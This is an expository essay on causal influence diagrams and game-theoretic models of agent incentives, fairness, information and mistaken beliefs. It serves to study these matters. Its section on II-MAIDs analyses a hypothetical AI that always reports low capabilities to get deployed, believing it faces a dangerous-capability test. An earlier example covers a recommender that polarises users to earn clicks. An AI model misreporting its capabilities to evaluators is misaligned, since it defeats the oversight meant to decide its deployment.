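Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study causal influence diagrams, which are causal games with only one agent. One of their examples is a university that uses a computer model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their grade at university. The model observes the applicant's high school and gender and then makes a prediction. Its payoff is the accuracy of that prediction. The graph contains the chain

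race → high school → education → grade → accuracy,

together with information edges from high school and gender to the prediction, and an influence edge from the prediction to accuracy. In this imaginary group of applicants, gender has no effect on anything except possibly the prediction.

Suppose half of the applicants went to North School, where 80% go on to get good grades, and half went to South School, where 30% do. The model gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

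A variable X has value of information if observing it before the decision D lets the agent achieve a higher expected utility. If V* is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve, the condition is

V*(with the edge X → D) > V*(without it).

Given the school, a model predicts good grades for North and poor grades for South, and is right 75% of the time. Without that information, the best it can do is predict good grades for everyone, which is right 55% of the time. Observing the school is therefore worth 0.2.

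To test whether a variable X has value of information, we draw an information edge from X to the decision if there isn't one already. We then treat the decision and everything else the agent observes as known, and look for an unblocked path from X to a utility variable downstream of the decision. High school passes because it affects the grade through education. Gender and race both fail, race because its only connection to the grade runs through high school, which the model already observes. The test doesn't apply to variables that the decision affects, since the agent can't observe those before deciding.

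There is a response incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, a change in X would change the decision in some circumstances. The agent doesn't have to observe X. The test is to delete the information edges from any observations that failed the previous test, then look for a directed path from X to the decision. Race passes this test because it affects the high school, which affects the prediction.

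A variable has value of control if the agent could achieve more by choosing how that variable responds to its parents. To find such variables in the graph, we make the same deletions and look for a directed path from the variable to a utility. If the grade predictor could send every applicant to North School, it would be right 80% of the time instead of 75%. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites an older description of this value as the most a decision maker would pay a wizard to control the variable. It adds that such a value need not predict what the agent does. For example, none of the grade predictor's predictions can move an applicant to another school.

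An agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive only on variables it can influence. It has one on X if its influence on X affects its expected utility. The test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Here, only accuracy itself is on such a path.

| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
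| **Race** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Gender** | No | No | No | No |
| **High school** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Education** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Grade** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Accuracy** | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Possible incentives and actual ones

"Yes" in this table means only that the incentive exists for some probabilities and payoffs on the graph. If 60% of South's pupils got good grades instead of 30%, the model would predict good grades for both schools and be right 70% of the time, whether or not it saw the school. The school would still be correlated with the grade, but knowing it would not change the best prediction. High school would therefore have no value of information, and there would be no response incentive on race, even though the arrows are the same.

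A negative result is stronger than a positive one. Everitt and colleagues prove for all four concepts that if a variable fails the test, no set of numbers on the graph can produce the incentive, and if it passes, at least one set does.

If there is no response incentive on gender, at least one optimal policy ignores gender, but others may use it. For example, at a school where exactly half the pupils get good grades, the model could predict good grades for women and poor ones for men without losing accuracy. A badly trained model might also use gender in a way that makes its predictions worse.

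The tests also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and their results depend on the arrows being right. Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know many of the arrows because they chose what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for. Designers can justify the arrow from high school to the prediction this way, but not the one from race to high school, which is a claim about society.

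### Race, gender and fairness

Response incentives have a close connection with counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if changing A would not have changed the decision for anyone. Formally, for every decision d, every set of observations pa_D and every pair of values a and a′ for the attribute,

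P(D_a′ = d | pa_D, a) = P(D = d | pa_D, a).

Here D_a′ is the decision the agent would have made if the attribute had been a′. With the original numbers, the model predicts poor grades for everyone from South School. If some of those pupils would have gone to North School had their race been different, the model would have predicted good grades for them, so its policy is unfair in this sense.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. An older test checks only for a directed path from the attribute to the decision. In the grade example, both race and gender have such a path, so a model could be unfair about either. But only race can have a response incentive, so it is the only one of the two for which unfairness can improve accuracy.

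The suggested remedy is to remove high school from the model's inputs. The model then has no response incentive on race or gender. In our example, it would predict good grades for everyone, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 55%.

Race can now have value of information, though, because the model's inputs no longer include the school, which made race redundant. If the university later added an input that revealed race, using it could make the model more accurate. Value of information is therefore a poor test of whether a system is unfair now, but designers can use it to identify unfairness that new data could introduce.

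### A website that changes opinions

Instrumental control is easier to see in Everitt and colleagues' other main example, a system that chooses which posts to show a user. Its payoff is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The system observes a model of the user's original opinions, but not the opinions themselves.

Suppose calm posts leave a user moderate and angry posts polarise them. The invented probabilities of a click are as follows.

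| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm posts** | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Angry posts** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The system can get 0.3 with calm posts or 0.6 with angry ones, so it shows angry posts. To find out whether it benefits from its influence on opinions, we keep the angry posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after calm ones. The probability of a click falls to 0.2. In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, in some situation pa_D and for some alternative decision d, every optimal policy satisfies

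E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D].

The right-hand side is the agent's ordinary expected utility, here 0.6. The left-hand side is its expected utility if only X responded as though the decision had been d, here 0.2. The agent chooses angry posts only because they influence the user's opinions, since calm posts would do better if the user stayed moderate.

Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. In our example, calm posts would then score 0.3 and angry ones 0.2, so the system would show calm posts. If the prediction includes the effects of earlier posts on the user, the system again has an incentive to influence the user. One way to exclude those effects is to train the separate model on posts offered individually.

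The redesign removes the reward for changing users' opinions, but their opinions may still change. If moderate users preferred angry posts, the new system would show them angry posts and polarise them as a side effect. The definition deliberately excludes side effects, so someone who wants to protect users' opinions needs to check for them separately.

This example also shows that control can be valuable because of the information it provides. The system's model of the user affects clicks only through the choice of posts. Fixing that model at a constant value would be useless, but making it track the user's opinions more closely could increase clicks.

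### Four reasons to care about a decision in a game

With several agents, a decision may matter to the agent who makes it only because of how somebody else will respond. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, identified four reasons why an agent might care about its decision, and matched each with a pattern of paths in a MAID. Let agent A make decision D and agent B make decision D′. Put informally, the patterns require these paths:

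| Pattern | Paths in the graph |
|---|---|
| **Direct effect** | A directed path from D to A's payoff, through nobody else's decision |
| **Manipulation** | A directed path from D to B's payoff that avoids D′ |
| **Signalling** | Unblocked paths from something upstream of D to B's payoff, given B's other observations, and to A's payoff, given A's other observations |
| **Revealing or denying** | A path that leaves D along an arrow, passes through a collider that B observes, and reaches B's payoff |

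Manipulation, signalling, and revealing or denying need two further paths. A directed path from D to D′ with no decision in between lets A affect B's situation, and a directed path from D′ to A's payoff makes A care what B does.

The hiring system in the job market has a direct effect because an offer or a rejection determines the firm's payoff without anyone else having to act.

As an example of manipulation, suppose a town council cares only about traffic and decides whether to make parking free at the railway station. A commuter sees the price and chooses between the train and the car. The price affects the commuter's payoff, and the commuter's choice affects the council's. "Manipulation" is a technical term here and doesn't imply deception, since the commuter knows what the council is doing.

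The worker in the job market can signal temperament by going to university. Temperament affects both the worker's payoff and the firm's, but the hiring system observes only whether the worker went to university. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go, a degree improves a worker's chance of an offer because only hard workers have one. In the equilibria where everybody goes or nobody does, whether a worker went reveals nothing about temperament, although the graph is the same.

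To illustrate revealing or denying, suppose the seller of a house decides whether to admit a surveyor. Neither side knows the house's condition, but the buyer will see any report. The report is a collider because it depends on both the seller's decision and the house's condition. The buyer gains 2 from buying a sound house and loses 4 from buying an unsound one. If half of such houses are sound, a buyer without a report expects to lose 1 and refuses, so the seller should admit the surveyor and sell half the time. If 80% are sound, a buyer without a report expects to gain 0.8 and buys. The seller should then keep the surveyor out, because a report would reduce the chance of a sale from 100% to 80%.

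An agent's gain from revealing information depends on how the other agent reasons. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers an agent who judges each action by the worst outcome it thinks possible. In a small game tree, this cautious agent moves right and its opponent gets 2. If the opponent reveals information that raises the cautious agent's worst-case payoff from moving left above that from moving right, the agent moves left and the opponent gets 3. Information that doesn't change which move has the higher worst-case payoff doesn't change the agent's choice, so an opponent can't always get the move it wants.

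### When a decision matters at all

An agent cares about a decision if, for at least one set of observations, two of the available actions have different expected utilities. Pfeffer and Gal's main theorem is that if all agents use "well-distinguishing" strategies, every decision an agent cares about has at least one of these four patterns. Conversely, if a pattern is present, the agent cares under some payoffs and probabilities on the graph. As with the single-agent tests, the agent may still not care in the game at hand.

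The theorem assumes that agents use well-distinguishing strategies, which treat two situations differently only if the difference matters to the agent's decision. Without this condition, a firm choosing between two equally good applicants could hire whoever uses a blue envelope. The colour of the envelope would then matter to the applicants, although none of the four patterns is present. The condition excludes this rule because the colour makes no difference to the firm. It may also exclude some equilibria, but Pfeffer and Gal show that at least one always remains.

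The theorem can also make a game smaller. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, find decisions without a pattern, replace each with a uniformly random draw, and delete the information edges into it. They also delete edges from observations that an agent doesn't need, and repeat this until nothing changes. One deletion can lead to others. For example, an adviser's memo may matter only because it influences a manager. If the manager's decision has no pattern, replacing it with a random draw leaves the adviser's decision without a pattern, so that decision is replaced too.

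Antos and Pfeffer prove that the order of deletion doesn't affect the result. An equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original if the deleted decisions are made at random. The search takes polynomial time and can make solving the game exponentially faster. They also suggest using the patterns to explain a recommendation to a person, who may find it more helpful to hear that a choice will encourage somebody else to cooperate than that it belongs to a Nash equilibrium.

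### Information that hurts the agent who receives it

A lone agent who maximises expected utility can't lose by seeing more before it decides, provided that looking is free and changes nothing else. The agent can always ignore the new observation, so every policy it had before is still available. Adding the information edge can only enlarge the set over which it maximises, and therefore

V*(with the edge X → D) ≥ V*(without it).

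This argument fails in games because the other agents may respond to the new edge. In a version of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other. Agent one's payoff comes first.

| | Agent two swerves | Agent two drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent one drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two drivers choose simultaneously. If the other driver swerves with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p for swerving and 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p for driving straight. These are equal at p = 1/2, so there is an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time and gets 2.5 on average.

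If we add an information edge from agent one's decision to agent two's, agent two sees agent one's move before choosing, and both agents know this. Agent two will swerve if agent one drives straight, since 2 is better than 1, and drive straight if agent one swerves, since 4 is better than 3. Agent one therefore gets 4 by driving straight and 2 by swerving, so it drives straight. Agent two swerves and gets 2, 0.5 less than without the edge.

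Agent two would like to ignore what it sees but cannot credibly do so, because once agent one is driving straight, agent two does better by swerving. The game still has a Nash equilibrium in which agent two drives straight whatever agent one does and agent one swerves. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because it depends on an empty threat.

Agent two loses because agent one knows about the observation. If agent two looked secretly while agent one still swerved half the time, agent two would get 4 when agent one swerved and 2 when it didn't, for an average of 3. Observing agent one's move therefore raises agent two's average payoff by 0.5 if done secretly, but lowers it by 0.5 if agent one knows.

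This comparison depends on which equilibrium of the simultaneous game we start from. The game also has two pure equilibria, in which agent two gets 4 or 2, so the public observation could reduce its payoff by 2 or leave it unchanged. But information can also hurt an agent when the simultaneous game has only one equilibrium. Suppose two firms bottle spring water at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. If they choose quantities simultaneously, the only equilibrium is for each to sell 4 at a price of 4, for a profit of 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's quantity before choosing its own, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for the first to sell 6 and the second 3. The price is then 3, and the second firm's profit falls from 16 to 9.

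Public information is not always useful. The firm in the job market gains nothing in equilibrium from seeing who went to university. If its hiring system could observe temperament, it would hire all the hard workers and nobody else, and the firm would get 1.5 instead of 0.5.

### Several decisions and several agents

If we hold the other agents' policies fixed, their decisions become chance variables, and an agent with one decision faces a single-agent problem. The tests from *Agent Incentives* then apply unchanged. For example, the worker in the job market can have an instrumental control incentive on the offer, because a directed path runs from the worker's university decision through the offer to the worker's payoff.

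This covers observations that nobody else knows about, such as agent two's secret look in Chicken. The test correctly shows that agent one's move can have value of information for agent two, but it can't show that a public look would be harmful. To see that, we have to compare the equilibria of two games. When a game has several equilibria, we also have to decide whether an incentive must be present in all of them or only some, and each version would need its own theorem.

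*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (2021), a summary by Everitt, Carey and colleagues of their work, listed the extension to several decisions and several agents as future research. Researchers have since made the most progress on one agent with several decisions. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved that a graphical test for value of information is complete if the agent has sufficient recall, which means that its relevance graph has no cycles.

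Agents who forget are harder to analyse, because an early decision can serve as a message to the agent's later self. Someone who hears tonight that it will rain, and knows they will forget, can tie a knot in a handkerchief. The forecast is worth hearing only because the knot will remind them to take an umbrella. Lee and Bareinboim proposed a test for such cases in 2020. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proved that some of the test's conditions are necessary, but left others unproved.

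For games, the definitions of incentives and reasoning patterns are more developed than the tests for identifying them from the graph's arrows. Hammond and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that causal games can express the earlier models of both. However, the single-agent theorems on value of information don't establish when a public observation helps or harms its recipient in a game, and the completeness proofs for response and control incentives in *Agent Incentives* cover only a single decision. The PyCID library can search a MAID for the four reasoning patterns, but in 2021 Hammond and colleagues left open which of them arise when agents play a refined equilibrium, such as a subgame perfect one.

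## What if agents disagree about the game, or about each other's beliefs?

In a MAID, agents can have private information, but the graph and its parameters are common knowledge, which means that every agent knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. In the job market, for example, the firm can't observe a worker's temperament, but everyone agrees that half of all workers are hard-working.

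Now suppose the workers believe this and assume that the firm agrees, while the firm believes that only a quarter of workers are hard-working. The workers might play the equilibrium in which nobody studies and everyone gets a job. But a firm with that belief does better by rejecting everyone, so the workers get 0 instead of the 5 they expected. To predict this, we need to know what the workers believe about the share of hard workers, what the firm believes about it, and what the workers think the firm believes, but a MAID has only one factor, P(t), for all three.

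### Types and the common prior

In a three-part paper of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to turn uncertainty about the game into ordinary uncertainty about a move by chance. The result is a Bayesian game in which each agent's private type includes its beliefs about the other agents. Chance draws the types from a distribution that everyone knows, the common prior. In equilibrium, every type tᵢ of agent i chooses a policy that maximises

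Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × EUᵢ(π | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the possible types t₋ᵢ of the other agents. An ordinary MAID can represent such a game, as the job market shows.

For example, two companies bid for a field that contains oil with probability 0.5. One of them has drilled a test well, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the test indicates oil, that company's probability rises to 0.8, while the other's stays at 0.5. The other company knows that its rival's probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The common prior determines such beliefs about beliefs at every level.

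However, a common prior allows only disagreements that come from different information. If both companies had seen the same test and still openly held probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, no common prior could explain their beliefs. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that agents with a common prior can't disagree about the probability of an event if their probabilities are common knowledge. Defenders of the assumption argue that rational agents with the same information ought to agree, while critics reply that it is very restrictive. In their textbook, Michael Maschler, Eilon Solan and Shmuel Zamir point out that the situations with a common prior have measure zero among all possible ones, so beliefs picked at random would almost never have one. This result doesn't show how often real agents' beliefs are compatible with a common prior.

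One can also restore a common prior artificially by changing the payoffs. A company that puts the probability of oil at 0.8 makes the same choices as one that puts it at 0.5 and has payoffs 1.6 times as large if there is oil and 0.4 times as large if there isn't. This is the same ambiguity that let two different job markets share one payoff table. The adjusted model still predicts the company's choices correctly, but it no longer describes what the company believes or wants.

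### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, drop the common prior by drawing a graph whose nodes are MAIDs. Each node, called a block, represents one mental model of the game. Inside a block, each decision has a "Mod" variable for every agent, which gives that agent's probabilities for which block the decision maker is using. If Bob thinks Alice has a 70% chance of simply following an expert's advice and a 30% chance of working out her best response, his Mod variable for her decision puts 0.7 on a block where she follows the advice and 0.3 on a block where she chooses freely.

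Their most successful example is rock-paper-scissors, which Alice and Bob play over many rounds. The only Nash equilibrium is for each to choose every move with probability 1/3. A player who does this is guaranteed to break even on average. To do better, Bob has to predict Alice's moves. An algorithm looks for patterns in her past moves and predicts that she will play rock this round.

| Block | Assumption | Resulting move |
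|---|---|---|
| **Automaton** | Alice follows the pattern | Alice plays rock |
| **B1** | Bob thinks Alice uses Automaton | Bob plays paper |
| **A1** | Alice thinks Bob uses B1 | Alice plays scissors |
| **B2** | Bob thinks Alice uses A1 | Bob plays rock |
| **A2** | Alice thinks Bob uses B2 | Alice plays paper |

Two more levels of reasoning would bring Alice back to rock, so Bob needs to consider only three models of her. Suppose he assigns probabilities of 0.5 to Automaton, 0.3 to A1 and 0.2 to A2. His expected payoff is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from paper, 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from rock and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 from scissors, so he plays paper. He revises the probabilities as he sees more of her moves.

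Gal and Pfeffer tested a program of this kind against ten leading entries from a tournament for computer players, playing 10 matches of 3,000 rounds against each. It won every match, including those against a version of the tournament's winner, Iocaine Powder. But they had disabled the feature that returned Iocaine Powder to the Nash equilibrium when it was losing, and they limited the other programs to the last 100 rounds of history, though their own used only the last four. The result suggests that the program could detect how many levels its opponents were using, but not that it would have won the original tournament.

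### When agents don't follow their best policy

A network of influence diagrams also separates what an agent should do from what it will do. If an agent's Mod variable for its own decision points to a different block, the agent will not choose by its best judgement. An equilibrium therefore lists two policies for each decision, the best response and the one the agent actually follows. Best responses take into account what every agent will actually do, including the agent's own later decisions.

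In one example, a toothpaste company decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Sales are high with probability 0.7 if it advertises and 0.5 if it doesn't. But once the executives have paid for an advertisement, they will believe the probability is 0.9. According to Gal and Pfeffer, a company that foresees this bias should not advertise.

Their printed profits don't support this, because increasing production after advertising is the right choice anyway, with an expected profit of 28 compared with 23. The example works if we raise the loss from overproducing after an advertisement from 70 to 150:

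| | Expected profit | What biased executives expect |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertise, increase production** | 4 | 48 |
| **Advertise, keep production steady** | 23 | 41 |
| **Don't advertise, keep production steady** | 15 | 15 |

An unbiased company should advertise and keep production steady. A company that knows it will increase production after advertising should not advertise, since 15 is better than 4. (Several equilibria in the paper's baseball examples don't follow from the printed payoffs either. In the main one, a manager tells a runner to steal a base a fifth of the time, although staying put is better whatever the other team does.)

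### Blocks compared with types

Every network of influence diagrams can be converted into one large MAID, which has separate copies of the variables for different blocks and agents. An ordinary MAID can therefore describe the same situations, but it doesn't mark which variables are real and which exist only in an agent's beliefs.

Gal and Pfeffer prove that every Bayesian game is equivalent to one of their networks, whose size is at most proportional to the game's. Converting a network into a Bayesian game by brute force can produce a game exponentially larger than the network, but they accept that a more compact conversion may exist.

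They also argue that networks are clearer than Bayesian games. In a Bayesian game, a poker player's type includes both her cards and her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs. A network represents the cards as variables she observes and the opinion as a choice of block. When two agents disagree about a chance event, a Bayesian game averages over the event and puts the difference into their payoffs, so we can't tell whether the agents have different beliefs or different preferences.

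### A test that the AI misunderstands

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) starts from the true game and attaches each agent's beliefs to it. In its example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI knows its capabilities and reports them as high or low. The human sees both the report and the true level, and uses them to test whether the AI is honest. The AI's payoff is 1 if it is deployed and −1 if not. The human's payoff is 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The AI should therefore tell the truth, and the human should deploy it only if it does.

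But the AI thinks it is taking a test for dangerous capabilities. In the game it imagines, the human sees only the report, gains 1 from deploying a system with low capabilities and loses 5 from deploying one with high capabilities. The AI therefore always reports low. The human deploys the AI when the report is true, but sees the lie and refuses when it is false. The AI expects 1 every time but averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of either game, because the AI would do better to be honest in the real game, and the human couldn't check the report in the imagined one.

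An incomplete-information MAID (II-MAID) consists of a set of agents, a set of "subjective MAIDs", and one member of that set, S\*, which describes reality. Each subjective MAID contains an ordinary MAID and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the whole set of subjective MAIDs. Here, two are enough:

| Subjective MAID | Game | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
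| **Sᴴ (reality)** | Honesty test | Sᴴ | Sᴬ |
| **Sᴬ** | Capabilities test | Sᴬ | Sᴬ |

We can find beliefs at any level by moving through this table. In reality, the AI is certain of Sᴬ. In Sᴬ, the human is also certain of Sᴬ, so the AI believes that the human believes this is a capabilities test. Each further step leads back to Sᴬ, so the AI thinks the capabilities test is common knowledge. The human knows which of the AI's beliefs are wrong.

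The definition includes a coherence condition, which says that agents know their own beliefs. An agent evaluates a policy profile by averaging over the games it considers possible:

EUᵢ(π) = Σ_S Pᵢ(S) × EUᵢ(π in S),

where Pᵢ is the agent's belief in S\*.

No common prior could produce these beliefs. Under a common prior p, the probability of each subjective MAID must equal the average probability that an agent gives it. The AI gives Sᴴ a probability of 0 in both rows, so p(Sᴴ) would have to be 0. But the human is certain of Sᴴ, and updating cannot turn a probability of 0 into certainty.

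### Why Nash equilibrium predicts too little

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to game trees with incomplete information and no common prior, at the stage where agents know their own types. The translation preserves each agent's expected utility under its own beliefs, so it also preserves Nash equilibria. They also prove that an II-MAID has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies if it has finitely many subjective MAIDs, its variables have finitely many values, and its agents have perfect recall.

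However, they doubt that these equilibria are good predictions. The human is certain that this is an honesty test, so what the human would do in the capabilities test doesn't affect the human's expected utility. Any behaviour there is a best response, even deploying at random. The AI is certain that it is in the capabilities test, so it responds to that behaviour. In an equilibrium where the human would deploy at random, the AI expects this even though it believes that the human is rational and has a clear reason to act otherwise.

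If the human's choice in the imagined test is a coin toss that ignores the report, the AI is indifferent between all its policies. Every AI policy is therefore part of some Nash equilibrium, so we can't use Nash equilibrium to predict what the AI will report.

Their alternative assumes that beliefs about beliefs stop at a finite depth. At depth 0, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. An agent at depth k has beliefs about agents at depth k − 1 or lower. We solve the lowest level first, replace the beliefs at that level with the policies they lead to, and repeat until we reach the real game.

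The evaluation example uses a depth of 3 and assumes that the AI thinks the human expects honest reports. The human the AI imagines would deploy it only if it reports low, so the AI always reports low. The real human anticipates this, checks the true level, and deploys the AI only if the report is honest. This is the outcome we would intuitively expect.

### The cost of stopping at a fixed depth

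Foxabbott and colleagues argue that humans and AI agents may hold only finitely many levels of belief. Experiments on people support this. When Rosemarie Nagel asked groups in 1995 to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, most first guesses were consistent with only one or two steps of reasoning. But a model that stops at a fixed depth needs an assumption about the agent at the lowest level, which can affect the result.

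In the evaluation, this assumption is that the imagined human expects honesty, although honesty would not be in the AI's interest there. If the imagined human expected the AI to always report the opposite of the truth, they would deploy it only after a report of high. The AI would then always report high, the real human would deploy it only in the 10% of cases where this was true, and the AI's average payoff would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the imagined human expected random reports, deploying would be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 whatever the AI said, and the AI would have no reason to prefer one report over another. Foxabbott and colleagues describe their solution as respecting common knowledge of rationality, but this holds only above the level where they fix a policy by assumption.

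In some games, the assumption at the bottom level matters less as we add levels. In the spring-water market, where the price is 12 minus the total quantity, a firm's best response to a rival that sells q is 6 − q/2. If we start with a rival that sells nothing, successive best responses are 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125. Each step halves the distance to the equilibrium quantity of 4, so stopping after five levels leaves an error of 0.125. But in rock-paper-scissors, each level changes the move, and the sequence never settles.

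Adding levels of belief may not be enough, even when the levels seem to agree. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with his electronic mail game, retold here with two allied generals. They gain by attacking together if the enemy is weak, but a general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses more than a joint victory would gain. The enemy is more likely to be strong than weak. Only the first general learns which, and if the enemy is weak, a message goes to the second. The two sides then automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a small chance of getting lost.

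If the second general hears nothing, the enemy is probably strong, so he holds back. If the first general sends a message and gets no confirmation, her message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. The second general is then probably holding back, so she does too. The same argument applies to every later message. The generals therefore never attack, even after twenty messages, when both know that the enemy is weak, both know that they both know it, and so on for many levels. A modeller who recorded only the first ten levels couldn't distinguish this from common knowledge, under which a joint attack is an equilibrium.

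A finite model can sometimes represent infinitely many levels of belief. In the II-MAID above, one row that refers to itself covers every level of the AI's beliefs. Gal and Pfeffer likewise allow cycles between blocks. In one of their examples, Bob thinks a baseball runner is slow and Alice thinks the runner is fast, and each block refers to the other, so two blocks cover every level. This works when beliefs repeat, but not when every level adds something new, as with the generals' messages.

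### Fitting the wrong graph to real data

So far, the agents' mistaken beliefs have been given. Economists have separately studied what agents would learn from experience if they had the wrong causal graph. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of a voter who sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight.

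Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, models an agent with a subjective graph R and access to long-run data. The true distribution of the data is p. The agent learns the probability of each variable given its parents in R, and multiplies these together:

p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(x_k | parents of X_k in R).

Each factor is correct, but their product can be wrong if R is missing a necessary arrow. Extra arrows do no harm, because the agent can learn from the data that they make no difference.

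Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, illustrates this with a dieter who decides each day whether to take a supplement. The dieter is healthy half the time, whatever they take. Good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs k. A blood chemical is abnormal only if the dieter is unhealthy and hasn't taken the supplement. The true graph is therefore

supplement → chemical ← health,

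but the dieter believes that

supplement → chemical → health.

Let q be the share of days on which the dieter takes the supplement. The chemical is normal on all of those days and on half of the others, so it is normal on (1 + q)/2 of all days. The dieter is healthy on half of all days, and the chemical is normal on every healthy day. The probability of good health is therefore 1/(1 + q) given a normal level and 0 given an abnormal level.

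The dieter takes this correlation to mean that the chemical affects health. The supplement guarantees a normal level, so the dieter expects a 1/(1 + q) chance of good health from taking it. Without the supplement, the level is normal only half the time, so the dieter expects half that chance. The apparent benefit is 1/(2(1 + q)), although the real benefit is zero.

The apparent benefit depends on how often the dieter takes the supplement. If the cost k is 0.4, a dieter who never took it would see a benefit of 0.5 and start, and one who always took it would see a benefit of 0.25 and stop. Spiegler looks for a "personal equilibrium", in which the agent's behaviour generates data that make the same behaviour look optimal. The benefit equals the cost when the dieter takes the supplement with probability q = 0.25. The dieter then believes that the chance of good health is 80% with the supplement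 and 40% without it, and gets an average payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4, whereas never taking it would give 0.5. The definition also requires the agent to try every action occasionally by mistake, so that there are data on all of them.

A dieter who compared health on days with and without the supplement would discover the mistake. Spiegler (2014), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, suggests why the dieter might not discover it. Some records might show only the supplement and the chemical, while others show only the chemical and health. If the dieter fills in each missing value using the chemical, the completed records fit the wrong graph exactly.

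Checking average forecasts wouldn't help either. The dieter correctly forecasts a 50% overall chance of good health (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%). In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler (2016) proves that an agent's forecasts are never systematically biased if and only if the agent's graph is "perfect", meaning that any two variables with arrows into the same third variable also have an arrow between them. The dieter's graph is perfect because no variable in it has more than one arrow into it, but it still leads to a bad decision.

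### Mistakes about another agent's information

The same method applies to games. In a bargaining example from Spiegler, a seller knows what an object is worth to her and asks for exactly that price. The buyer doesn't know the object's value, but it is worth a fixed amount more to the buyer than to the seller. The buyer makes a bid and pays that amount for the object if it is at least the asking price. The buyer's graph has no arrow from the object's value to the asking price, so the buyer overlooks the seller's better information.

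Suppose the object's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the object is worth 0.2 more to the buyer. A bid of x succeeds with probability x, and the objects sold at that price are worth x/2 to the seller on average. The buyer's expected profit is therefore x(x/2 + 0.2 − x), which is highest at a bid of 0.2. But a buyer with the wrong graph thinks the average is 0.5 whatever the bid, and so maximises x(0.5 + 0.2 − x) by bidding 0.35. This buyer expects a profit of about 0.12 but gets about 0.009 on average, less than half of the 0.02 that the best bid would earn.

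### Competing narratives

In *A Model of Competing Narratives* (2020), Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler use incorrect causal graphs to explain political disagreement. A narrative is a causal graph that links a policy to an outcome, usually through another variable. One example, from the survey *Narratives in economics* (2021), links trade policy to employment through imports from China. Politicians offer different narratives, and the public judges policies by the ones it selects. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people are drawn to hope and so choose the narrative and policy that together promise them the most.

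We can apply this rule to the supplement, with k = 0.4 and q now standing for the share of people who take it. Under the true narrative, that the supplement does nothing, people who don't take it expect a payoff of 0.5. Under the false one, people who take it expect 1/(1 + q) − 0.4. If nobody took the supplement, this payoff would be 0.6, and people would switch to the false narrative. If everybody took it, the payoff would be only 0.1, and people would switch to the true one. In equilibrium, both payoffs are 0.5, and one person in nine believes the false narrative. Both narratives persist because the false one is attractive only while most people act on the true one.

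This explains how disagreement can last even when everyone sees the same data, but only if people choose beliefs for the outcomes they promise rather than for their accuracy. Ambuehl and colleagues report that economists' work on wrong causal models is still largely theoretical.

### What each approach permits

| | Disagreement without a common prior | Levels of belief about beliefs | Mistakes about the graph |
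|---|---|---|---|
| **Types with a common prior** | No | Unlimited | Only if the prior includes the mistaken graph as a possibility |
| **Networks of influence diagrams** | Yes | Finite, or unlimited through cycles | Yes |
| **II-MAIDs** | Yes | Finite or unlimited | Yes |
| **Spiegler's subjective graphs** | Yes, if agents have different graphs | None built in | Yes, with probabilities learned from real data |

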